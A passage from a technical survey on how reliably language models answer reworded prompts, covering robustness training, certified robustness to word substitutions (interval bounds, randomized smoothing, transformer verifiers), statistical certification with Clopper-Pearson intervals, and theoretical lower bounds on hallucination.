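| PPCL | 0.124 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 63.1 |
| CoIN | 0.119 | 51.0 | 38.4 | 58.8 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 59.4 |

Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 41% compared with mixed templates, but lowered the average score by about two points. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, it reduced the variance by 55%, from 0.124 to 0.056. It hardly reduced the gap between the best and worst templates on the Llama model, which was still 29 points.

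The benefit mostly disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. Prompt-TIES lowered the variance from 0.031 to 0.026 on the larger Llama model and made no real difference on Qwen3-8B. Both models had much lower variance than the small ones with every method.

Improvements on familiar material also carried over poorly to new tasks. Training on mixed templates rather than a single template cut the small Llama model's variance by 62% on the tasks and templates used in training, but by only 11% on new ones. PPCL made the model's output probabilities more similar across familiar templates than plain mixing did, but slightly less similar on new tasks.

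One of Sadrieh's experiments bears on the idea that models are sensitive to wording because they fail to cluster equivalent prompts. He changed CoIN to act on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer. On the two small models, prompts for the same question became much more similar to each other than to prompts for different questions. Yet the variance stayed the same or got slightly worse, and the average score fell by 0.4 points on one model and 4.4 on the other. Sadrieh measured the angle between hidden states, while Liu and Chu measured distance, so this isn't a direct test of their formula, but it suggests that clustering equivalent prompts is not enough to make a model's answers robust.

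### A lower average still permits failures

A variance of 0.067 is an average over many questions. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, a question that the model got right in half the templates would have a variance of 0.25. An average of 0.067 could mean that the model answered about 27% of these questions correctly in only half the templates and the rest correctly in all of them. Any one of those wrong answers would rule out a guarantee that covers every tested template.

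Lower variance can also come from consistent errors. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the model trained with mixed templates had been especially unstable. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer in every template for four of the six, but one of those four answers was wrong.

The average also covers only the templates tested, 5 to 15 per dataset. A user may type something quite different, and the results on new tasks show that robustness to familiar wordings doesn't reliably extend to others.

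## Proofs that cover every permitted word substitution

A universal guarantee rules out failures for every input in a stated set, which lower average variance does not. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues proved such guarantees for small models that classify text in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). One task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A proof for a review shows that the model gives the correct label under any combination of substitutions from a fixed list of similar words.

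Models trained in the usual way often fail this test. One classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

### The number of permitted variants

Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight replacements for each word, taken from its nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. They then used a language model to remove any replacement that made the text much less probable. An attacker could change every word at once, but only to replacements on the lists made for the original text.

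Suppose each of 30 words in a sentence can be kept or replaced with one of five others. That makes 6³⁰ possible sentences, or about 2.2 × 10²³. Testing a billion of them per second would take about seven million years. The median IMDB review had 10³¹ variants, and the most for any review was 10²⁷¹. Testing a sample can reveal failures but can't rule them out, so a proof has to cover all the variants at once.

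### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain that number for every permitted variant. The calculation follows the same path as a normal run of the model:

1. Turn the words into intervals. For each entry of a word's vector, take the smallest and largest values among the permitted words. If "film", "movie" and "picture" have 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2 in the first entry, the interval is [0.8, 1.2].
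2. Pass the intervals through weighted sums. Suppose the network computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest possible score is 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0, and the largest is 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.0.
3. Pass them through the other operations. For a function that never decreases, apply it to both ends of the interval. For a product of two numbers, multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results.
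4. Check the interval for the final score. If a score above zero means "positive", an interval of [1.0, 2.0] proves that every variant gets that label.

This covers all the variants in one pass. It took five seconds for 1,000 reviews, while a search for error-causing variants of the same reviews took over three hours.

The intervals always contain the true values, but they may also contain impossible ones. For example, if x lies in [0.8, 1.2], x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gets [0.8 − 1.2, 1.2 − 0.8] = [−0.4, 0.4]. Each layer of a network starts from the previous layer's widened intervals, so the error grows with depth. If the final interval is [−0.3, 2.0], the proof fails, even though the model may be right on every variant.

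### Training a model to be provable

Jia and colleagues got useful proofs only by changing how they trained the models. They used the same intervals to compute an upper bound on the worst error any permitted variant could cause, and added this bound to the training objective. Training then adjusted the parameters to tighten the intervals as well as make the answers more accurate.

The table shows the results on IMDB for a convolutional network, which reads a few neighbouring words at a time. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which the proof shows that the model labels every variant correctly. The attack searches for variants that cause errors.

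| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Standard, plus four random variants of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training with the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews that a model gets right on every variant lies between the figures in the two columns, because the attack may miss some failures and the proof may miss some successes. For the model trained on random variants, the true share could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the model trained with the interval bound, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point.

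This training reduced accuracy on the original reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, and accuracy on the original sentences fell from 83% to 79%.

Measuring certified accuracy also requires knowing the correct labels. For a new, unlabeled review, the same calculation can prove that all variants get the same label, but not that the label is correct.

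### Randomized smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gets certificates without examining the network. It builds a new classifier around an existing model. The classifier replaces each word of the text with a random choice from up to 100 related words, runs the model on many of the resulting texts, and returns the most common label. Researchers call this method randomized smoothing and the new classifier a smoothed classifier.

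Changing "good" to "great" can't shift the vote much if the two words have mostly the same related words, because the random texts then come from nearly the same pool. For each word i, let qᵢ be the share of its related words that it has in common with its least similar permitted replacement. Ye and colleagues prove that if an attacker may change every word of a text with L words, each label's share of the vote can change by at most

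`q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L`

The leading label might lose q while the runner-up gains q, so the leading label is safe if its lead is greater than 2q. For 20 words with 99% overlap each, q is 0.18 and the lead must be more than 36 percentage points. With 95% overlap, q is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Long reviews can still pass because many words have 100% overlap. This happens when a chain of synonyms links 100 words or fewer, because those words all get the same set of related words.

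The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original model. The original model may misclassify a particular variant even when the majority vote is correct, so someone who sends that variant directly to the original model has no protection. The guarantee covers every permitted substitution, but it has a small probability of error because Ye and colleagues estimate the vote from a sample, for example at 99% confidence.

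An attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model on IMDB from 91% to 20.1%, while a smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%. On a set of Amazon reviews, a smoothed convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the method of Jia and colleagues. On IMDB, raising the limit on the number of related words from 20 to 100 increased the convolutional network's certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%, but raising it to 1,000 reduced accuracy on the original reviews to 67.54%, presumably because the random texts no longer resembled the reviews.

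Certified accuracies from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the substitution list and the test data. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% on IMDB, but their method scored 79.74% with the synonyms that Ye and colleagues used. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 90.58% on Yelp reviews and 76.45% on IMDB, about seven points above the next best method on each. Its IMDB figure is well below the 87.35% reported in *SAFER*, even though SAFER was one of the methods it outperformed.

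Smoothing is probably less suitable for factual questions than for reviews. Reviewers usually express their opinion several times, so a few bad replacements can leave the label unchanged. "Australia" appears only once in "What is the capital of Australia?", and replacing it at random could change the correct answer.

### Proofs for transformers

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers, the attention-based networks behind BERT and most current language models. They bounded each number in the network by two linear functions of the input instead of an interval with fixed ends. The two terms in x − x then cancel to give exactly 0.

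Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Take x in [0.8, 1.2] and y in [0.4, 0.6] again. Their product is at most 0.6x + 0.8y − 0.48. At x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, this bound equals the product, 0.40. At x = 1.2 and y = 0.5, the bound is 0.64, but the product is only 0.60. Small errors like this accumulate over thousands of multiplications in each layer.

Shi and colleagues tested models with one to three layers and a hidden size of 256, on sentences of at most 32 words. Their verifier lets the vector of one word (or two, in shorter sentences) move in any direction, rather than only to words on a synonym list, and finds a distance within which the label provably stays the same. The table gives these distances for changes to a single word, averaged over ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest actual word that changed the label.

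| Layers | Proved with plain intervals | Proved with linear bounds | Nearest word that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest word that changed the label hardly varied with depth, but the certified distance shrank quickly. This suggests that the deeper models were no more fragile and that their bounds were looser. The last column covers only actual words, though, and a vector between two words might change the label at a smaller distance. A certified distance of 0.072 may also be of little use, because there may be no other word that close to the original.

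In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) certified distances 28 times larger on average than the best earlier method did. They represented uncertain numbers as sums with shared terms. For example, x could be 1 + 0.2e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Any other number that depends on x contains the same e, so the errors can cancel. They were also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by a synonym.

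These verifiers give up some precision to save time, and *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) notes that their value depends on how close the bound is to the true worst case. That paper instead looks for the exact smallest change that alters a prediction. Exact verification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

Word substitution also leaves the length of the text unchanged. Inserting a word moves every later word to a new position, which affects a transformer's calculation. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a method that can handle insertions and other edits. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the type that generates text one token at a time, but the result in the title concerns a single-layer model.

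Recent tests still use small models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage". The paper improves the bound on products. In the example above, 0.4x + 1.2y − 0.48 is also a valid upper bound, and it is exact where the first one was too high. Shi and colleagues always used the first bound, while the new method searches for the best mixture of the two for each multiplication.

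Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on models with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. All the tasks involved sentiment and a change to a single word. The largest improvement was on a six-layer model, where the certified distance was 3.6 times that of the 2020 method. They didn't compare their method with that of Bonaert and colleagues, so it isn't clear which gives tighter bounds.

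### From small classifiers to large generative models

No one appears to have proved a comparable guarantee for a large generative model. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, methods that analyse a network's parameters don't work for such models because the methods don't scale, they lose too much precision, companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, and each new architecture would need its own verifier.

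*BEAVER* points out that existing verifiers assume each input has one output, so they can't handle a language model's answer when it is drawn at random. With greedy decoding and a one-token answer, the task becomes classification with one label per token in the vocabulary, and the verifier has to show that "Canberra" has the highest logit for every variant. For longer answers, it can repeat the proof token by token as long as every variant produces the same text. A reasoning model would probably write different reasoning for each variant, and the proof would have to cover all of it.

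Size and loose bounds are largely engineering problems that tighter bounds or more computing power could ease. Jia and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 0.1% to 74.2% by training for it. But exact verification is NP-hard, so progress may depend on building models that are easy to verify, which made Jia and colleagues' models less accurate. They left open whether intervals could give useful bounds even for machine translation, whose output is also text.

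Outsiders can't run these verifiers on a model whose parameters are secret, but the company that owns the model could run one and publish the certificate. Randomized smoothing doesn't need the parameters, though it requires running the model many times for each question.

Better verification can't prove a false statement. If the permitted set includes the paraphrases that made GPT-5 lose correct answers in tests by Yu and colleagues, no method can certify those answers without changing the model.

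### Defining "the same meaning"

The specification is a problem because a verifier needs an exact set of inputs, and "same meaning" has no formal definition. A list of similar words only approximates the set of prompts with the same meaning.

Such a list allows some changes that alter the meaning. In the examples from Jia and colleagues, "worst" became "toughest" and "till this comes out on DVD" became "unless this comes out on DVD". A reader can still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but substitutions like these can change the answer to a factual question. Another permitted change, from "biggest" to "greatest", was harmless in "the biggest letdown", but it turns a question about Australia's biggest city into one about its greatest city, which has no agreed answer.

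The list also leaves out most ordinary paraphrases. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" differ in word order and sentence structure, so word-by-word substitution doesn't turn one into the other. A proof that covers 10³¹ variants of a review may therefore omit the rewording a user is most likely to try.

Longer lists would not solve this, because a chain of words, each similar to the next, can end at a word with a very different meaning. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, which would have guaranteed robustness automatically. But 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would have ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They instead defined every substitution relative to the original text, so a certificate for one sentence covers its permitted variants but not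 the variants of those variants.

A language model could judge which paraphrases have the same meaning, as in several of the studies above, but the guarantee would then cover only the paraphrases that the judge accepts. *BEAVER* accepts a similar limitation for outputs, since properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification. For inputs, interval methods would also be hard to apply, because they rely on a separate list of options for each word, and the set of paraphrases that a judge accepts doesn't separate cleanly into such lists.

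Chaudhary and colleagues call word lists and similar specifications "toy" examples that are not useful for systems with a broad public. That is fair for a chatbot, but narrower sets can be both exact and useful, such as the formats that FormatSpread can generate or the prompts that software can send by filling in a fixed form. However fast computers are, people have to decide what counts as the same question in ordinary English and state their decision in the specification.

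### Short questions and exhaustive testing

The huge numbers of variants come from long texts. If each of the six words in "What is the capital of Australia?" had six permitted options, there would be 46,656 variants, and a tester could run them all. On a deterministic system, correct answers to all of them would establish a universal guarantee for that set and configuration, without any analysis of the network. A hosted model may answer differently next time, so the result would cover only the tester's runs.

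The number of variants to test rises quickly with prompt length. Ten words with six options each give about 60 million variants, and adding one sentence of background before the question can make exhaustive testing impossible. A short list of whole-sentence paraphrases that people have checked is easier to test completely and may be closer to what users type.

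## Statistical certificates over a distribution of questions

When there are too many prompts to test them all, a tester can draw some at random and calculate what the results imply about the rest. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, applied this to questions that a program generates from a database of facts. Each certificate bounds the probability that a model correctly answers a question drawn from a stated distribution. They first called the method QuaCer-C and published the work in 2026 as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

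### Generating questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each node is an entity, such as a person or a disease, and each link is a relation, such as "birth date". Chaudhary and colleagues used Wikidata5m, which covers 5 million entities and includes text from their Wikipedia pages, and PrimeKG, a medical graph with about 17,000 diseases and 4 million relations.

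For Wikidata5m, the program builds each prompt as follows:

1. It starts from a fixed entity, picks a path length at random and follows links to another entity. From Chandler Bing, a character in the sitcom *Friends*, one path leads to the actor Matthew Perry and then to his birth date. The program rejects a path if the same relations could lead to a second answer.
2. It turns the path into a question that hides the later entities: `Chandler Bing → (actor) → (birth date) → ?`
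3. It picks a random alias for each name and relation. For example, one question may use "leader of" and another "chief of".
4. It adds the sentences needed to answer the question, taken from the entities' Wikipedia text.
5. In the noisy setting, it also adds a distractor text and shuffles the order of the information. The distractor describes an entity that fits one step of the question but leads nowhere. If the question is where a politician's child studied, the distractor could describe another child whose university the graph doesn't record.
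6. It lists several answer options, one of them correct. In the noisy setting, it uses distractors as wrong options where it can.

A single starting entity yields a median of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ different questions, so nobody could test them all.

The medical prompts use nine question patterns, such as "Which drug treats both disease A and disease B?" The program fills in the entities and picks one of at least five English phrasings. It uses only one name for each entity, because medical synonyms might not mean exactly the same thing.

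The prompt tells the model to begin its response with "correct answer:" and the number of an option. The oracle is a short program that searches for that phrase and the right number, ignoring small formatting errors such as extra spaces. A correct answer in any other form counts as wrong. Abstention also counts as wrong, though other kinds of guarantee treat it more leniently.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

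Suppose a model answers a randomly drawn prompt correctly with unknown probability p. If a tester draws n prompts independently, the probability of exactly i correct answers is `C(n,i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ`, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains every value of p that the observed result doesn't make implausible. Suppose the model got k answers right. At 95% confidence, the method rules out a low value of p if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of k or more correct answers. It rules out a high value if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. The ends of the interval, p_L and p_U, are therefore the solutions of two equations:

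`Σ_{i=k}^{n} C(n,i) × p_L^i × (1 − p_L)^(n−i) = 0.025`

`Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n,i) × p_U^i × (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = 0.025`

If every answer is wrong, the lower end is 0, and if every answer is right, the upper end is 1.

The interval misses the true rate only when the sample is unusually good or unusually bad, each of which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The method needs no approximation and works for any sample size. It is usually conservative. When Chaudhary and colleagues simulated 1,000 intervals at each of ten true rates, the share that contained the true rate was almost always above 95%.

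In the Canberra example, the model answered 17 of 20 wordings correctly. It would have a 2.5% chance of getting 17 or more right if its true rate were 62.1%, and a 2.5% chance of getting 17 or fewer right if its true rate were 96.8%. If the tester had drawn the wordings independently from a stated distribution, these two rates would be the ends of a 95% confidence interval, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the 80% claim. Even if the model had answered all 20 correctly, the lower end would be only 83%.

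### How many samples a high rate needs

A developer who needs only a lower bound can put the whole 5% error on that side. If the sample contains no failures, the equation for the lower bound becomes `pⁿ = 0.05`. Showing a rate above 99% then takes 299 samples, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Success rate to show, at 95% confidence | Samples needed with no failures | Samples needed with one failure |
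|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each additional nine in the rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many samples. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts, so 299 are enough whether the distribution covers a thousand prompts or 10¹⁵.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses this arithmetic for inputs of about 43,700 events each. An input passes only if the system reads every event correctly. With 299 flawless inputs, the lower bound is 99.003%, and a single failure reduces it to 98.4%. The inputs contain about 13 million events in total, but errors within an input may be related, so the events count as only 299 samples. For the same reason, a tester who draws 15 facts and asks each in 20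 wordings does not have 300 independent samples.

Good models will often fail such a test. A model with a true rate of 99.5% has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 samples. The developer may then be tempted to retry with a new sample. A model with a true rate just below 99% has almost a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Developers can prevent this by fixing the number of samples and the random seed in advance and reporting every attempt.

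Developers can also use a confidence bound to decide whether to deploy a model. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested small models on tasks such as choosing a tool or approving a computer command. A model passed only if the lower confidence bound on its score exceeded a threshold set by simpler software. None of the 28 combinations of model and task passed under any of four wordings. In a related test, a 4-billion-parameter model that re-ranked search results scored 48.6%, above the threshold of 47.9%, but did not qualify because its lower bound was 45.6%.

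Hu and Ramachandran used other interval methods, which are approximate. They also treated each wording as fixed, so their intervals apply only to new test items in the same wording. An interval that also covered new wordings would require drawing the wordings at random.

### Results for models from 2024

Chaudhary and colleagues drew 250 prompts for each certificate. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds from a 2025 preprint of the work. All the models are old by current standards.

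| Model | General, clean | General, noisy | Medical, clean | Medical, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83% | 43–56% | 96–99% | 89–96% |
| Phi-3 14B | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 11B | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Llama 1B | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

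Larger models generally did better. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, an earlier version of the work, found the same for even older Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models.

Noise lowered the bounds for every model, most of all for Gemini 1.5 Flash on general questions. The noisy setting adds distractor text, shuffles the information and makes the wrong options more tempting all at once, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from each change. Shuffling alone resembles the superficial changes in the formatting studies, whereas distractor text makes the reading task harder.

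The averages also don't show differences between certificates. Each model has 50 certificates on general questions, one for each starting entity. A model could have a lower bound of 95% for questions that start from one entity and 60% for questions that start from another. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of error, so two or three of the 50 could be wrong about the true rate.

Overlapping intervals can leave a comparison between models unproven. On a fixed set of medical questions without noise, Phi-3 14B scored 98% and Llama 11B scored 97%. With noise, Llama had the higher bounds. Chaudhary and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that ordinary benchmarks can mislead. They consider one model proven better if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound, but the two models' average intervals overlap by one point, so the reversal doesn't meet that criterion.

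The preprint's appendix also reports average bounds of 46% to 58% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 72% to 83% in the main results, in what appears to be the same clean setting. The two experiments may have used different questions. If so, the certified rate depends heavily on the questions in the distribution.

Chaudhary and colleagues certified five open models in both 16-bit and compressed 4-bit form. The 4-bit version had the worse average lower bound in 19 of 20 comparisons. Many of the intervals overlap, but the pattern supports issuing a separate certificate for each version.

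### Reading the answer or remembering it

These certificates mainly concern reading comprehension, because the prompt supplies the text needed to answer the question. A model that has never encountered Matthew Perry's birth date can find it in the prompt. The 2026 title, which replaced "knowledge comprehension" with "reading comprehension", describes the test better.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the text either, since it may have remembered the date from training. A wrong answer may mean that a distractor misled a model that would have answered correctly without any context.

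To certify stored knowledge, a tester could remove the context and keep the same questions and arithmetic. However, the model could still score points by guessing, because the questions are multiple-choice. The worked examples in the prompts list five options, and random guessing among five would score 20%. On noisy general questions, the average interval for Llama 1B starts at 22%.

### Choosing the prompt distribution

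A certified rate is an average, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate on any particular wording. A model with a 97% success rate could still fail every time on a wording that accounts for 2% of the distribution.

Rare failures can also go undetected. If a model always fails on a group of prompts that makes up one in a thousand draws, a sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none of them. The certificate would still be valid, because those failures lower the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but the missing prompts might be the ones about a dangerous drug combination.

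The largest uncertainty is whether users ask questions the way the distribution assumes. Suppose a model answers 99% of textbook wordings and 60% of casual wordings correctly. If 90% of the test prompts use textbook wordings, its success rate on the test is 95.1%. If only 30% of users' questions are worded that way, the model will answer 71.7% of them all correctly. Drawing more samples from the test distribution would make the 95.1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate users experience.

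This error can be limited if no prompt is more than c times as likely among users as in the test distribution. The users' failure rate is then at most c times the test failure rate. In this example, casual wordings are seven times as common among users, so the bound is 7 × 4.9%, or about 34%, and the actual failure rate is 28.3%. With a certified failure rate below 1% and c equal to 5, at most 5% of users' prompts would fail. But the bound doesn't apply if users type prompts that the generator could never produce, because then no value of c is large enough.

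That is a serious problem for the general questions, because few people would type `Chandler Bing → (actor) → (birth date) → ?`. The medical phrasings are more natural, but they come from a short list of templates. To apply either set of certificates to real users, we need evidence that the model does equally well on what those users type.

Other choices in the generator affect the rate. Chaudhary and colleagues picked starting entities with many links or many neighbours, which are probably better documented than most. They also chose the path length before the path, so that short paths would not dominate. Both choices are reasonable, but a different mix of easy and hard questions would change the certified rate for the same model.

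A company with a log of real questions could draw its sample from the log instead. The certificate would then cover the questions in that log, as long as someone can determine the correct answers. It would become less relevant as users changed, for example if the company launched in another country. For the Canberra question, the tester could draw wordings from such a log or have a program combine openings, word orders and levels of formality at random.

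### Estimating the spread between templates

A certificate for the average also doesn't show how much the score varies between templates. One model might score 90% with every template, while another scores 100% with half of them and 80% with the rest. If the tester draws templates and questions at random, both models have a success rate of 90%.

Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) designed PromptEval to estimate this spread. Running 100 templates on every benchmark question would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary test. PromptEval runs only some of the combinations and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. In the simplest version, each template i has an ease θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is:

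`P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))`

A prompt template's result on one question helps to estimate its score on the others. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as two ordinary tests. A developer can use that distribution to find, for example, the median score or the score that 95% of the templates exceed.

PromptEval gives more detail than a Clopper-Pearson interval but a weaker assurance. Under assumptions about the statistical model, its estimates approach the true distribution as the amount of data grows, but the theory doesn't bound the error for a particular test. The simplest version also has no term for the interaction between template and question, which arises when a template suits one question and not another. This interaction accounted for more than half of the variability in Sadrieh's tests. Omitting it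 matters less for a template's average score than for predicting individual answers. PromptEval also covers only the templates it is given, so its results depend on the choice of prompts as much as a certificate's do.

### Writing specifications in Lumos

Tests of medical knowledge, bias and safety need different prompts but can use the same statistics. Chaudhary and colleagues built the programming language Lumos so that testers can write each prompt distribution as a short program.

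For a medical question, the program first specifies the confidence level, the number of samples and the interval method. It then draws a random drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease for which the drug is unsafe. It inserts the two diseases into a template that asks for the drug, sends the prompt to the model and checks the response. Lumos repeats these steps for each sample and computes the interval. The tester assigns weights to the possible draws, so the assumption about how often each question occurs is explicit and easy to change.

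The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore starts each run from the same program state and makes fresh random draws. It also requires that outside tools keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. A language model that judges the responses, for instance, needs a new session each time. If a developer updated a hosted model halfway through a test, that would violate the assumption.

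A valid interval can still measure the wrong thing. In one Lumos test, Qwen2-VL, an older model that can interpret images, judged whether a right turn was possible in simulated street scenes. The test always counted yes as the correct answer. The interval for the model's success rate was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain, with 200 scenes in each condition. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the errors in rain as a critical safety failure. But in one of their examples, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which a cautious driver might accept. The test shows that the model rarely said yes in heavy rain, but the claim that this was unsafe depends on accepting yes as the correct answer.

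### Are these the strongest guarantees available?

Lumos uses black-box certification, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues claim that black-box statistical certification provides "the strongest attainable guarantees" for real-world deployments.

Statistical certification avoids two obstacles to verifying large commercial models, because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the model's size and sampling doesn't require access to the model's parameters. A single failure also lowers a certified rate only slightly.

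However, the claim is too broad, because exhaustively testing a deterministic system gives a universal guarantee for a small set, such as the 46,656 variants of the Canberra question. Testing a random sample of 299 would take fewer queries, but it could not rule out failures among the untested variants.

Synonym substitution is another exception. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, uses a form of smoothing to certify large language models against it. As with SAFER, the certificate covers the smoothed system, not the original model. But it is meant to hold for every permitted substitution in a given text, which an average over random prompts can't guarantee.

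*Lumos* contains a third exception. One of its tests draws random prompts and applies BEAVER's bounds to each. The result is still statistical across prompts, but it covers the model's whole distribution of responses, whereas ordinary sampling covers one response per prompt. The certificate is stronger because the test uses more than the model's text output.

The claim is more plausible for someone who can only send prompts to a model, has too many possible prompts to test, and doesn't want to change how the system answers. That describes many customers of AI companies. Even for them, "strongest" is hard to define. A 99% success rate over a broad distribution doesn't imply a universal guarantee over 50 approved wordings, or the reverse. Software that sends only those 50 wordings needs the universal guarantee, while the success rate is more useful for a public chatbot, if the distribution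 resembles what its users ask.

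## Guarantees for models that may decline to answer

Chaudhary and colleagues' certificates count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Many users would prefer that response to a false answer, so other guarantees limit only how often a system answers falsely. A system that always declines would meet any such limit but be useless, so developers want one that answers as many questions as possible within an agreed error rate. Several theorems imply that some false answers are unavoidable, though each allows some abstention.

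### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often certain models generate false statements. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, those that no rule or pattern reveals, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed ideal training data, in which every document is true, contains at most one such fact and is drawn independently. They also assumed that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no clue which unseen statements are true.

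The model must also be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match the frequencies in real text. If it generates each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements must make up one in a million of real statements each, on average. With at least 99% probability, the share of generated statements that are false then satisfies

`false share ≥ S − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n`

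where n is the number of training documents and S is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. The argument has three steps:

1. S estimates how much of any new text would state facts missing from the training data. To see why, remove one training document at random. The chance that its fact appears in none of the others is exactly S.
2. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, which is roughly S.
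3. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the model can't tell which are true. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

Suppose there are a million documents, 20% of them state a fact found in no other document, and falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model would generate false statements at least 19% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than S, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general.

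The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear in thousands of documents, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia. It does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. A model can also avoid the lower limit by giving up calibration. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would generate no falsehoods, but its miscalibration would be about 20 percentage points, which would reduce the lower limit to zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

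### Why a model that can say "I don't know" still guesses

The 2023 theorem covers text generated without a prompt, so the model has no question to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added prompts and counted "I don't know" as a valid response. They showed that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but false ones. One can turn any language model into a classifier by calling a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false responses. The test set for this classifier is half real text, all of it valid, and half falsehoods picked at random. Without prompts, the result is

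`error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ`

where δ is the difference between how much of the model's own output and how much of the real text lies above the cut-off.

To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts a fraction a of the falsehoods and rejects a fraction b of the real text, so its error rate is (a + b)/2. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction a of its output. If δ is small, about a fraction b of its output also lies below the cut-off. Each valid response there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid responses make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the cut-off must be false.

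For birthdays, each question has one correct date and 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues derived a version of the limit for such facts, in which S is the share of training examples whose question gets an actual answer exactly once:

`error rate ≥ S − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ`

With N = 100 million examples and S = 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

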